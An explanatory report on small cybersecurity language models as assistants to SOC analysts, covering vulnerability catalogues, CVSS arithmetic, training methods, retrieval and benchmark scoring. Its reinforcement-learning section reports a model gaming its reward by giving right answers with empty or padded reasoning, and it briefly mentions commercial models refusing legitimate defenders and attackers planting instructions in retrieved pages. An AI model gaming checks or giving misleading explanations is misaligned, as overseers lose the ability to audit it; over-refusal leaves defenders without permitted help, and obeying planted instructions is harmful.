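# Small language models as assistants to security analysts: how to test them and how to judge their misuse

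## Background: the analyst's work and the small security model

A small security model is a text-generating language model with roughly 0.3 to 20 billion parameters that developers have trained further on cybersecurity material. It can run on one graphics card or less. Companies and researchers offer such models as assistants to security analysts, the people who watch an organisation's computers for signs of attack, decide which newly published software flaws need attention, and deal with intrusions. An analyst can ask the assistant to explain a flaw, classify it, summarise a report or suggest what an alert means. Whether a given model is suitable depends on the analyst's tasks and the consequences of a wrong answer.

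### What analysts do

Most analysts work in a security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors systems and responds to incidents. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025) describes a common way of dividing the work into four tiers. Tier 1 analysts, often junior, sort the alerts that firewalls, intrusion detectors and operating systems produce. For each alert, they check which machine is involved, how important it is, and whether the remote address is on a list of known attackers. They then either close the alert as a false alarm or pass it to tier 2, which investigates these alerts and repairs any damage. Tier 3 handles major incidents and hunts for intruders who have not set off an alert, and tier 4 manages the operation.

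Analysts spend much of the day sorting alerts, and there are usually more than they can read. Habibzadeh and colleagues put labour at 80 percent of the SOC budget and cite industry estimates of 1.8 to 4 million unfilled security jobs worldwide. The wide range suggests that the number of unfilled jobs is not well known.

Analysts also judge whether a new vulnerability affects anything their organization runs, how serious it is, and how soon to patch it. They read threat intelligence, which describes attackers and their methods, and pull out the file names, addresses and techniques worth searching for in their own logs. After an incident, they write it up for managers, the next shift and sometimes regulators. Nearly all of this is reading and writing, which is why language models look well suited to it. The harm from an error varies widely, from a few minutes wasted on a clumsy summary to an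 attacker who may stay inside the network for weeks because someone closed a real intrusion as a false alarm.

### One vulnerability in the public catalogues

Analysts share a set of public catalogues, and developers of security models rely heavily on them to train and test their models. Each catalogue either has an entry for Log4Shell, a flaw from December 2021, or has a place where it would fit.

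Log4j 2 is a library that Java programs use to write log files. One of its features replaced certain expressions in a log message with values it looked up, if necessary from a directory server. An attacker could put such an expression in text the program was bound to log, such as the browser name sent with a web request. The library then contacted a server the attacker chose, and loaded and ran code from it. The attacker needed no password and no help from a user.

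The CVE programme gives each publicly known vulnerability one identifier and one record. The Log4j flaw's identifier is CVE-2021-44228. Its record, MITRE's *Apache Log4j2 JNDI features do not protect against attacker controlled LDAP* (2021), credits the discovery to Chen Zhaojun of Alibaba's cloud security team and contains a description, the affected versions and dozens of links. On the day of publication, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added the flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, a list of flaws that attackers are already using.

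Even a record this famous is an unreliable answer key because it is inconsistent about which versions are affected. In the change history on the National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2021-44228* page, an early description covers versions up to 2.14.1, while the current one covers versions through 2.15.0, with some exceptions. The machine-readable part of the CVE record marks 2.15.0 as unaffected. A model that learned one of these texts can answer a question about versions fluently and still contradict another.

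CWE is a catalogue of weakness types, the kinds of mistake that lead to individual vulnerabilities, or CVEs. Developers of small security models often report scores on root-cause mapping, the task of naming the CWE behind a given CVE. The CVE record for Log4Shell lists three CWEs: CWE-502 (the program rebuilds objects from untrusted data), CWE-400 (an attacker can exhaust the program's resources) and CWE-20 (the program does not check its input properly). *CVE-2021-44228* (2021), from Spain's cybersecurity institute INCIBE, lists only CWE-20, so a model that answers CWE-502 would be marked wrong against that list even though the CVE record includes it.

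CVSS is the standard formula for scoring the severity of a vulnerability from 0 to 10. In version 3.1, the base score depends on eight metrics. Four concern the attack: where an attacker can launch it from, how complex it is, what privileges it requires beforehand, and whether a user has to do something. Three concern the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability. The eighth, scope, is whether the damage reaches beyond the component that contains the flaw.

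One example is a flaw that an attacker can reach over the network, with low complexity, no privileges, no user action, unchanged scope and high damage on all three counts. Each "high" has a weight of 0.56, so the combined damage is 1 − (1 − 0.56)³ = 0.915, and the impact part of the score is 6.42 × 0.915 = 5.87. The exploitability part multiplies the weights of the four attack answers by a constant: 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89. The sum is 9.76, which the standard rounds up to one decimal place, giving 9.8. If the attacker first needs an ordinary user account, the weight for privileges drops from 0.85 to 0.62, exploitability falls to 2.84, and the score is 8.8.

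| | No privileges needed | Low privileges needed | Log4Shell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight for privileges | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| Exploitability | 3.89 | 2.84 | 3.89 |
| Impact | 5.87 | 5.87 | 6.05 |
| Total before rounding | 9.76 | 8.71 | 10.73 |
| Score | 9.8 | 8.8 | 10.0 |

Log4Shell differs from the first case only in its scope, which CISA's analysts marked as changed. For a changed scope, the standard uses a different impact formula, multiplies the total by 1.08 and caps the result at 10. The difference between 9.8 and 8.8 matters because a flaw's rating changes from "high" to "critical" at 9.0, and many organisations set patching deadlines by those labels. A model that misreads one phrase about user accounts can therefore give a flaw the wrong label.

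Specialists often disagree when they score the severity of a vulnerability. For the US Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026), three cybersecurity specialists scored a random sample of vulnerabilities, two specialists to each. The two gave the same eight answers for only 8 of 69 vulnerabilities. An AI model tested in the evaluation was about as inconsistent. This measure is strict, since two sets of answers can differ in one place and give nearly the same score, and NIST replied that its own analysts train for months and double-check their work. Still, it is hard to say what 90 percent accuracy at severity scoring would mean when trained people agree this rarely.

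MITRE ATT&CK, the last of the catalogues, describes what attackers do. It lists tactics, which are goals such as getting in or staying hidden, and the techniques that serve each one. The Log4Shell record has no ATT&CK entry, so the analyst has to supply one. The obvious start is technique T1190 (Exploit Public-Facing Application), under the tactic Initial Access. If the logs show that the intruder downloaded cryptocurrency-mining software, the analyst would add T1105 (Ingress Tool Transfer) and T1496 (Resource Hijacking). These later techniques depend on what the intruder did, so a model can't identify them from the CVE alone and needs evidence such as the logs.

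### More vulnerabilities, less official analysis

The yearly number of CVEs has roughly doubled since 2025. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 for 2026 by 13 November, and that the tracking site CVE.ICU had counted 97,664 a day later, up from 48,150 in all of 2025. In May, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General was still projecting a 2026 total above 60,000. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of what the firm is seeing to people using AI to search code for flaws.

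Attackers exploit very few of these flaws. VulnCheck reports a steady share of about 1.4 percent, which would be about 1,400 flaws this year. Google's count is far lower. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports 141 newly disclosed and exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The two organisations evidently define exploitation differently. On either count, the analyst must find a few urgent records among a very large number.

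Until recently a public body did much of the preparatory work. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which takes in every CVE record and adds a severity score, a CWE, references and a machine-readable list of affected products, a process NIST calls enrichment. For Log4Shell, the product list covers software and equipment from Cisco, Siemens, Intel, Apple and others, and is most useful to an organisation that never knowingly installed Log4j. The contract for this work lapsed in February 2024. The backlog of records awaiting enrichment stood at about 13,000 that June and more than 27,000 by the end of 2025.

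On 15 April 2026 NIST stopped trying to enrich every CVE in its National Vulnerability Database (NVD). NIST (2026) explained that submissions had grown by 263 percent between 2020 and 2025, and that its analysts could not keep up even though they enriched nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025, 45 percent more than in any earlier year. The NVD still lists every CVE, but analysts now give priority to those with the greatest potential for widespread harm. NIST moved the backlog of records from before March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category, and it no longer routinely adds its own severity score when the submitter has supplied one. According to *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard*, the NVD itself scored over 90 percent of new CVEs in early 2024 but only about an eighth by mid-2026.

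Most submitters still provide a severity score, but fewer of those scores are independently checked, and fewer records have product lists. CISA, which runs a parallel enrichment programme, stopped making product lists in December 2024, so the NVD is the only government source of them left. Analysts and their tools have to supply what is missing. NIST's *ITL AI Webinar* (2026) also announced work on an AI agent to help enrich NVD records. Small security models have long classified and scored vulnerabilities from old records as an exercise, and there is now a practical need for that work. Product lists are harder for a language model to produce, because the names must match NIST's dictionary exactly, and even large software companies have struggled to get the format right.

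### Parameters, open weights and fine-tuning

A language model is a mathematical function with very many adjustable values, called parameters or weights. Training sets these values so that the model predicts text well. The number of parameters determines what hardware the model needs. At two bytes each, 8 billion parameters take up 16 gigabytes of memory. Compressing them to half a byte each reduces that to 4 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary desktop graphics card. A model with a trillion parameters needs a rack of specialised machines.

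The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, and anyone can download, run and alter it. With a closed model, the customer sends text to the company's service and gets text back. Open weights let users fine-tune a model on their own terms. Fine-tuning continues a finished model's training on narrower material, which changes its parameters. For security models, this can mean more next-word training on a large body of security text (continued pretraining) or training on example requests with good answers (instruction tuning). An organisation can also leave the parameters alone and put the relevant documents into the prompt. This is the only option for a CVE published this morning, because no model of any size has been trained on it.

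The first widely used security language models, such as SecureBERT (2022), were encoders, which turn a passage into numbers that other software can use to sort, search or label text, rather than write text themselves. SecureBERT learned by filling in hidden words in security documents. In *SecureBERT 2.0*, Aghaei, Jain and colleagues (2025) rebuilt it at Cisco on 13.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), against 1.07 billion for the original, and added 53 million tokens of program code. About nine tenths of the text came from filtered web pages. The new version guesses a hidden noun correctly on the first try 56 percent of the time and a hidden verb 45 percent. It can find related reports, pick out names of malware and flag vulnerable code, but somebody has to train it on labelled examples for each new job. Generating models predict the next word, so they can answer whatever the analyst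 asks in writing. One model can then explain a flaw, name its CWE and draft the incident note. Developers have sought this flexibility in specialised models such as Foundation-Sec and CyberPal. It also makes errors harder to catch, because a generating model, unlike an encoder, can surround a wrong label with a plausible explanation.

### Why run a small model locally, and why not

Privacy is usually the main argument for using a small model. Security logs contain user names, internal addresses, customer records and occasionally passwords. Levi, Ohayon and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* that privacy and data-residency rules make it impractical for many enterprises to send such material to an outside service. Some networks, for instance in power stations or defence, have no outside connection. Levi and colleagues work for IBM, which develops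 the CyberPal models, so they have an interest in the conclusion. But both constraints are real, and better frontier models (the most capable general models of their time) would not remove them.

The cost argument for a small model depends on alert volume. Suppose a SOC receives 10,000 alerts a day and a model reads 4,000 tokens for each. At an illustrative price of $5 per million tokens, those 40 million tokens cost $200 a day, or $73,000 a year. A graphics card costs a fraction of that, though the organisation also needs someone to maintain it. At 200 alerts a day, the bill is under $1,500 a year, so the saving hardly matters.

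Refusals are another argument for a small security model. A defender who asks how an exploit works or what a suspicious script does uses much the same words as an attacker would, and commercial models sometimes refuse to answer. *Choose your fighter* (Bianco, 2026) describes a test by Cisco's Talos group of 66 combinations of Anthropic and OpenAI models and reasoning settings on a log-review task. Bianco allowed for retries after refusals and included the failed attempts in each model's cost. Access programmes for vetted defenders may weaken this argument for those who qualify.

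Frontier models, however, know more and reason better than small ones. Levi and colleagues report that their small models match or beat several frontier models on tests such as root-cause mapping, but the frontier models they name, including GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini, date from 2024 and early 2025. The tests are also short tasks with short answers. An investigation takes many steps, and the effect of a modest difference in reliability grows with each one. If every step has to be right, a model that is right 99 percent of the time completes twenty steps in 82 percent of cases, compared with 36 percent for a model that is right 95 percent of the time.

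Bianco also cautions buyers of frontier models that more reasoning effort often raised the cost without improving the result, and sometimes lowered the score. His test included no small local models, so it doesn't show how far behind they are on such work. An organisation that is allowed to send some of its data outside can have a small model read every alert and a frontier model examine the few that need closer study. A closed network rules out that option, so the useful comparison there is between one small model and another, or between a small model and analysts working unaided.

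## Training or choosing a specialised model

Most small security models start from a general model that another company has trained. Cisco's Foundation-Sec and Trend Micro's Primus start from the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1. IBM's CyberPal 2.0 models start from Alibaba's Qwen3 or from gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The developers then train the model further on security text, on example answers, or by rewarding correct answers.

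### Continued pretraining

In continued pretraining, the model predicts each next token in the security text, and training reduces the loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. Suppose a page lists a flaw under CWE-502, and the model gives "502" a probability of 0.1. The loss is 2.3. If training raises the probability to 0.5, the loss falls to 0.7. The text needs no labels, so the developer can use as much of it as they can find.

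Finding enough security text is harder. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report* (Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues, 2025) describes how Cisco collected it for Foundation-Sec-8B. Cisco's crawler started from a list of security websites and followed links only from pages that passed a relevance filter. Separate programs collected material from good sources that a general crawler handles badly. This produced more than 4 TiB of raw data, which Cisco cut to just under 25 GiB of clean text, about 0.6 percent. Much of what was removed was web-page code, but the filters also threw out about nine files in ten.

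The relevance filter at first accepted any page that contained at least one of about 800 security terms, which let in a lot of irrelevant text. The team then trained a small classifier on 26,000 documents, half of them about security, using labels from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. The classifier had an F1 score of 0.924 on documents held back for testing. F1 combines precision (the share of accepted documents that are relevant) with recall (the share of relevant documents that are accepted), and a perfect score is 1. Because the labels came from a language model, the score probably reflects agreement with that model more than with security experts.

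Cisco could have started from a public web dataset such as FineWeb, but the usual quality filters discard some of the most useful security text. FineWeb keeps a page only if a language detector scores it at least 0.65 for English. CVE records consist largely of version numbers, package names, dates and links, and Kassianik and colleagues show that the record for a 2016 flaw in the wiki software MediaWiki falls below this threshold. An ATT&CK page about stealing passwords from a Linux machine's memory fails another well-known filter. The team tried such filters on 1,000 sample documents and then dropped most of the filters. General models whose developers kept these filters may have seen fewer vulnerability records than their overall size suggests.

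Trend Micro built the pretraining text for Primus from FineWeb's security pages and a separate seed collection, according to *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026). The hand-picked seed sources include MITRE's catalogues, Wikipedia and security companies' publications, which should make up for some of what the English filter removes. The Primus text totals nearly 2 billion tokens.

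Before training, Cisco removed repeated paragraphs and personal information, and gave extra weight to documents about attackers' methods. Kassianik and colleagues report that the resulting text contained 5.1 billion tokens. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), also from Cisco, gives a figure of 8 billion for the same model's training text.

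The extra training on security text helped most with root-cause mapping, where accuracy rose from 63 to 72 percent, and hardly changed the scores on two broader tests of security knowledge. It also caused some forgetting. The same parameters store everything the model has learned, so training them on security text can disturb what they store about other subjects. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, the score fell from 61.7 to 59.3 percent. That drop is small, but MMLU would not reveal damage to skills such as following long instructions.

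Some of the gap remains in the finished models. Yang and colleagues report that Cisco's later reasoning model scores 68.3 percent on MMLU, against 69.8 for Meta's own chat version of Llama 3.1, and 43.3 percent on competition mathematics, against 47.9. An analyst who only wants vulnerabilities classified won't notice the difference, but a team that also expects the model to write scripts and do arithmetic should test it on those tasks.

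Continued pretraining alone doesn't produce an assistant. The base version of Foundation-Sec is a starting point for developers. It continues whatever text it receives and doesn't reliably follow requests, so Kassianik and colleagues had to put five worked examples before each test question.

### Instruction tuning

Instruction tuning turns such a model into one that answers requests. In *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report*, Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) explain how Cisco did this. After training the model on example answers, they used direct preference optimisation, which takes two answers to the same request and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. They also estimated that security made up between 0.2 and 1.8 percent of each of eight public collections of example requests and answers, so a developer who wants many security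 examples has to write or generate them.

IBM generated its training examples. Its earlier SecKnowledge collection has about 403,000, many based on entries in public catalogues. A program followed the links between related attack techniques, weaknesses and vulnerabilities and turned each path into a question with a reasoned answer. It also turned detection software's rules into explanations of how to spot an attack. These answers tended to be short and formulaic, so for CyberPal 2.0 Levi and colleagues had a larger model rewrite them.

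They first divided the collection into 105 tasks and gave each one a format, which lists the steps a good answer should follow. A language model drafted each format, and a security expert tried it on real examples and corrected it. The format for questions about defending against a known attack pattern requires a short description of the attack, the obstacles an attacker might meet, each documented defence with the weak point it addresses, and general advice. If the catalogue lists no defence, the answer has to state that.

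To gather evidence, a model next read the question and proposed two web searches, and a second model dropped any search unlikely to add something useful. The software kept at most two readable results per search, so each question had at most four documents. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b then used those documents to rewrite the old answer to fit the format. In one example, the old answer listed three skills that an attack requires and a difficulty level for each. The new answer explained the attack, why each skill matters and what goes wrong without it.

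A language model acting as judge chose the new answers 86 percent of the time and gave them 9.25 out of 10 for factual accuracy. However, it scored accuracy by comparing the new answers with the old ones, so a mistake in the added material could go unnoticed if it didn't contradict the original.

To find out which of these steps mattered, Levi and colleagues trained several versions of the smallest model, with 4 billion parameters, and ran each on nine security tests. The last column below shows the published average recalculated without root-cause mapping.

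| Training data | Average of nine tests | Root-cause mapping | Average of the other eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None from IBM (Alibaba's Qwen3-4B) | 65.2 | 50.0 | 67.1 |
| Original short answers | 68.6 | 57.8 | 70.0 |
| Rewritten, general formats, with search | 70.0 | 61.7 | 71.1 |
| Rewritten, expert formats, no search | 71.1 | 80.3 | 70.0 |
| Rewritten, expert formats, with search | 72.7 | 81.2 | 71.6 |
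| Same, with Llama 4 Maverick as the rewriter | 72.3 | 70.8 | 72.5 |

The experts' formats added almost 20 points on root-cause mapping and only half a point on everything else. Levi and colleagues conclude from the last two rows that the choice of rewriting model hardly matters. That holds for the average, but switching to Maverick lowered the root-cause mapping score by 10 points. IBM's method looks most useful for classifying vulnerabilities, and that benefit depends on how the developer prepares the data.

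The first row shows Alibaba's finished chat model, but IBM trained all the others from Qwen3-4B-Base, the raw version without Alibaba's instruction tuning, so the first row is also not a true "before" measurement. The starting point can matter a great deal. In a small experiment with the 8-billion-parameter size, the same training gave an average of 76.0 percent on three tests when applied to the raw version and 66.5 percent when applied to the chat version. A team that tunes a chat model for convenience may therefore get much less from its data, but a team that starts from the raw version has to supply everything the chat model already had, including conversational ability and refusals.

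Levi and colleagues tested only on security, so the amount of general knowledge the CyberPal models lost is unknown.

### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

Yang and colleagues trained Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning to write out its reasoning before it answers. They began with instruction tuning on about two million examples generated with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. More than a quarter of the examples dealt with security and about a third with mathematics and programming. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote five answers to each question and a program gave each answer 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong.

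The training method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced for mathematics in 2024. It compares each answer with the others to the same question. If the reward for answer i is rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose two of the five answers are right. The mean reward is 0.4 and the standard deviation is √(0.4 × 0.6) = 0.49. Each right answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.4) / 0.49 = +1.22, and each wrong one has an advantage of (0 − 0.4) / 0.49 = −0.82. Training makes the tokens of the right answers more likely and those of the wrong answers less likely, in proportion to these advantages. If only one answer is right, its advantage is +2.00, so a rare success has a stronger effect. If all five are right or all five are wrong, every advantage is zero and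 the question contributes nothing to training. The questions therefore have to be ones that the model answers correctly only some of the time.

A further penalty helps keep the model close to its state before this stage. Yang and colleagues credit this penalty and the modest amount of training data for keeping losses on most other tests small.

Root-cause mapping suits this training method because a program can compare the model's CWE number with the one on record. But the record can be wrong or incomplete, as with the Spanish institute's entry for Log4Shell, and training then makes the model less likely to give a defensible answer. Tasks without a short right answer, such as writing an incident report, can't be marked this way.

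During training, Yang and colleagues found that the model sometimes produced very long stretches of gibberish on subjects where it was weak. If training averages over all tokens, these long answers dominate. With four answers of 200 tokens and one of 4,000, for example, the long one gets 83 percent of the weight. The team solved this by averaging within each answer first, which reduces the long answer's weight to a fifth.

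The other problem was that the model learned to give correct final answers with empty or meaningless reasoning, which matters to anyone who plans to show its explanations to analysts. In Yang and colleagues' example, the reasoning was only the word "No", whatever the question. The marking program checked only the final answer, and Yang and colleagues think the training also favoured short outputs when all else was equal. They added a format penalty for missing, very short or repetitive reasoning, and the model went back to writing full explanations.

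The penalty ensures an explanation of reasonable length, but it doesn't check whether the explanation is true or whether the model used it to reach the answer. Before the penalty, the model was getting questions right with one word of reasoning, so it evidently didn't need the longer text for those questions. The reasoning it writes now may mix useful working with padding that avoids the penalty, and an analyst can't tell them apart by reading it.

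Yang and colleagues present the visible reasoning as a way for security staff to audit the model. It allows a limited audit. For example, if the explanation says that an attacker needs a user account, the analyst can check that against the vulnerability record. But a detailed explanation is no reason to trust a label more. A better check is to change a fact the explanation relies on, such as by editing the description so that no account is needed, and see whether the label changes.

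The reinforcement stage raised scores by 5.8 points on root-cause mapping, 9.7 on extracting attack techniques from reports, and 12.7 on following instructions. Scores on security knowledge barely changed or fell slightly. On Cisco's own multiple-choice test of multi-step security reasoning, the score fell from 44.0 to 41.1 percent. This stage seems to make the model better at using what it has learned and at giving answers in the required form, without teaching it many new facts.

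### Looking facts up at answer time

With retrieval, the facts stay outside the model. Software divides a collection of documents into passages, and an encoder such as SecureBERT 2.0 turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers. When an analyst asks a question, the encoder does the same with the question. The software then compares the two vectors, usually by the cosine of the angle between them:

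similarity = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

Here q is the question's vector and d is the passage's. Passages on the same subject as the question tend to score close to 1. The software puts the highest-scoring passages into the prompt, and the model answers from them. For a CVE number, a database lookup is safer, because an encoder may give nearly the same vector to two identifiers that differ by one digit.

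Retrieval can give the model a record published an hour ago or an organisation's own list of machines, and the analyst can open the source. Correcting a fact means editing a document, not retraining the model. But retrieval can't supply a judgement nobody has made. If a new CVE has no CWE, the software can fetch the description, but the model still has to work out the type of weakness, and training helps it do that.

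More documents don't always give better answers. Levi and colleagues used at most four when they prepared their training data, partly because long prompts can exceed a model's input limit and partly because models tend to make less use of the middle of a long input. Attackers can also plant instructions in retrieved pages.

There is little direct evidence on how much retrieval helps small security models. *CyberLLM-FINDS 2025* (Iyer, Bobadilla and Iyengar, 2026) compared three retrieval methods on ATT&CK questions. Plain passage retrieval scored 7.87 out of 10, a search through a graph of linked ATT&CK entries scored 7.16, and a combination of the two scored 8.00. The comparison used only five questions, a language model did the scoring, and no version without retrieval was tested.

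Levi and colleagues compared the CyberPal models with Google's Sec-Gemini v1, a much larger model connected to live threat intelligence. Sec-Gemini beat every CyberPal model on threat-intelligence knowledge, but the largest CyberPal model slightly outperformed it on root-cause mapping. This would make sense if lookup helps most with facts and training helps most with classification, although Sec-Gemini's size could also explain its lead.

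### Should fine-tuning add new facts?

Cisco and IBM disagree about whether instruction tuning should teach a model security facts. Weerawardhena and colleagues cite earlier research in which adding new knowledge at this stage made models more likely to invent things. A common explanation is that when example answers contain details the model had no basis for predicting, it learns to produce confident details in general, including false ones. Cisco therefore relies on continued pretraining for knowledge and uses instruction tuning mainly to shape behaviour. Weerawardhena and colleagues also found that including large amounts of security material in instruction tuning made their knowledge tests less useful for comparing candidate models.

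Levi and colleagues argue that training on expert-designed answers backed by documents is crucial for reliability. The documents reduce the number of false statements in the training examples. That doesn't fully answer Cisco's concern, which applies to true statements as well.

IBM's 8-billion-parameter model averages 80.4 percent on the nine tests, against 64.7 for Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct. But the two companies started from different base models, and IBM's, Qwen3-8B, already averaged 65.9 before IBM trained it further. In most of the tests, the model also only has to choose among given answers, and a model that does this well can still invent details when it writes freely. In the most relevant test, the model is given one explanation of why two catalogue entries are related and one of why they aren't, and must choose the correct one. IBM's training raised the 8-billion-parameter model's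 score on this test from 60.7 to 87.7 percent. This counts in IBM's favour, although recognising a false connection is easier than never making one up.

Cisco's training practice has also become less strict. It instruction-tuned its reasoning model on several hundred thousand security examples, including questions about CVEs, CWEs and ATT&CK. Much of this may have repeated earlier training, because the base model had already been trained on a great deal of similar material.

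IBM's approach appears to work well for knowledge that changes slowly, such as what distinguishes one type of weakness from another. Cisco's caution has little downside for details of individual vulnerabilities, because an organisation can look them up. A buyer can test whether a candidate model invents vulnerabilities by asking it about CVE numbers that don't exist and counting how often it describes a flaw.

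### Which route suits which need

Few organisations need to carry out this whole training sequence themselves. Most can download a model that Cisco, IBM or Trend Micro has trained, connect it to their own documents, and consider further tuning only if it fails at a particular job.

| Need | Route | What it requires | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers about new CVEs, the organisation's own machines or its procedures | Retrieval | Current, searchable documents | A missing or wrong passage leads to a wrong answer |
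| Classifying vulnerabilities that arrive without a CWE | A ready-made specialised model | Recent records with trusted answers, for testing | The model may repeat errors in the public catalogues |
| One job repeated many times a day | Fine-tuning on that job, then reinforcement learning if a program can check the answers | Thousands of good examples | New training when the job or the tools change |
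| Wide knowledge of a field that general models cover poorly | Continued pretraining | Billions of tokens and a computing cluster | Some forgetting, and instruction tuning still to do |

Alert triage is one job repeated many times. *Teaching AI to Reason Through Detection Triage* describes a version of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano that CrowdStrike tuned to reason through an alert before giving a verdict. CrowdStrike claims that the tuned model outperforms frontier models and allows more harmless alerts to be closed automatically. The model has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token, so it runs quickly. All 30 billion still have to fit in memory, which takes 15 gigabytes at half a byte per parameter.

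CrowdStrike also reports that a tuned Nemotron Nano wrote correct log searches 96 percent of the time. All these results come from the company's internal tests. CrowdStrike generated the training data from its own experts' knowledge and monitoring records, which few of its customers could match.

Tuning a model for a single job can take fairly modest computing resources. CrowdStrike tuned a larger Nemotron model to write log searches using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small addition to them. LoRA replaces a table of weights W with W + BA and trains only the two narrow tables B and A. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16.8 million numbers, while B and A with a width of 16 together hold 131,072, or 0.8 percent as many. An organisation can keep one general model and a separate small addition for each job.

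Among the ready-made models, a larger one isn't always better. The CyberPal models with 4, 8, 14 and 20 billion parameters average 72.7, 80.4, 81.8 and 80.3 percent on the nine tests, so most of the improvement comes between 4 and 8 billion. Levi and colleagues found that compressing the models to one byte per parameter lowered the average by less than a point, while compressing them to half a byte lowered it by about 3 points for the 4-billion model and 4 for the 8-billion one. Even at half a byte per parameter, the 8-billion model scores higher than the uncompressed 4-billion one and takes up half the memory.

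The length of text a model can handle may matter more than either. IBM trained the CyberPal models on passages of up to 8,192 tokens. Levi and colleagues left out a malware-analysis test because its reports are about 32,000 tokens long even when shortened. An analyst who wants to paste in a full day's log should check this limit first.

Models with fewer than 4 billion parameters suit narrow tasks. Iyer and colleagues tuned Google's Gemma-2B on 2,398 questions and answers about ATT&CK, using a single graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. They had to cut each training example to 397 tokens to fit in memory, and they capped answers at 200 tokens. The model could answer questions resembling its training examples but did worse at general security questions and at analysing logs.

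Even smaller models can be useful if they only have to classify things. Mayoral-Vilches cites SecureFalcon, a classifier with at most 121 million parameters that separates vulnerable from safe code with 94 percent accuracy on a collection of AI-generated programs. A model of this size can tag alerts or pick out file names on an ordinary laptop, and anything that needs an explanation can go to a larger model or an analyst.

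## Scoring the model on standard tests of vulnerability and threat knowledge

Developers of small security models support their claims mostly with scores on public sets of questions. A program can mark the answers, so a buyer can compare several models with little effort and rule out weak ones. Cisco, IBM and Google have reported results on CTIBench, one of these sets, but its scores are hard to interpret without knowing how each task awards marks.

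### How CTIBench works

*CTIBench* (Alam, Bhusal and colleagues, 2024) has five tasks built from public material on attackers and vulnerabilities. For the multiple-choice task, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote questions from pages about ATT&CK, CWE and various standards. The researchers checked about 3,000 of them by hand, removed those that had several right answers or no answer supported by the page, and kept 2,500. Each question has four options, and the score is the percentage of right answers.

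*AthenaBench* (Alam, Bhusal and colleagues, 2025), which describes a successor test, gives a sample question in which monitoring shows that the malware KONNI has altered a Windows component called ComSysApp to load a malicious library. The model must pick the best way to contain the malware from five options, such as resetting passwords stored in browsers. The right answer is to disable and audit ComSysApp and block the library. No other option mentions ComSysApp, so someone who has never heard of KONNI could guess the answer.

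The main set for root-cause mapping has 1,000 CVE descriptions, with labels from the NVD. MITRE's guidance includes the example of CVE-2018-15506, a flaw in the media software BubbleUPnP. The description mentions an "XML External Entity" attack and then lists what an attacker could do with it, such as reading files. MITRE advises ignoring the consequences and searching the CWE catalogue for the named mistake, which leads to CWE-611. The model's answer must match the label exactly, so a closely related CWE scores zero.

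In the severity task, the model gives the eight CVSS answers for a description, and software calculates the score from them. Alam and colleagues measured the average distance from the recorded score. Yang and colleagues at Cisco turn that distance into a percentage:

score = 1 − |predicted severity − recorded severity| / 10

An AthenaBench item shows how lenient this scoring is. It describes a flaw in the AutoGPT project on GitHub that lets an attacker run commands by giving a branch a malicious name and opening a pull request. The recorded answers include "no privileges" and give a severity of 9.8. A model could answer "low privileges" on the grounds that the attacker needs a GitHub account, which would give 8.8. It would still score 90 percent on the item, even though its answer lowers the rating from "critical" to "high". A model with an average score of 85.6 percent is off by an average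 of 1.44 points per vulnerability.

All five models that Alam and colleagues tested in 2024 overestimated the severity of vulnerabilities more often than they underestimated it. The models had the most trouble with privileges, scope, confidentiality and integrity, which vulnerability descriptions often leave out.

For technique extraction, the model reads a description of malware and lists the ATT&CK techniques it uses. There are only 60 descriptions, with 397 techniques between them. One describes Janicab, a Mac trojan that recorded sound, took screenshots, sent both to the attacker's server, restarted itself through a scheduled job and carried a valid Apple developer signature. The answer key lists four techniques: audio capture, screen capture, scheduled task and subverting trust controls. The score is F1. A model that found all four and added T1041, for sending stolen data over the attacker's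 control channel, would have a precision of 4/5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.89. It would lose marks for T1041 even though the description seems to support it.

In the fifth task, the model reads a report of an attack with the names removed and has to name the group responsible. GPT-4 got 52 percent of the 50 reports right in 2024. Groups go by many aliases, so a person has to check the answers, and Cisco left this task out.

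### Tests of broad security knowledge

CyberMetric has 2,000 multiple-choice questions drawn largely from standards and other publications. A language model helped write them, and security professionals checked them. SecEval has more than 2,000 questions in nine fields. GPT-4 wrote them from textbooks, product documentation and public catalogues. Some have several right answers, but Cisco kept only the 1,225 with a single right answer, which makes its version easier. SecBench covers subjects such as threat modelling and risk analysis, and Cisco used 595 of its questions.

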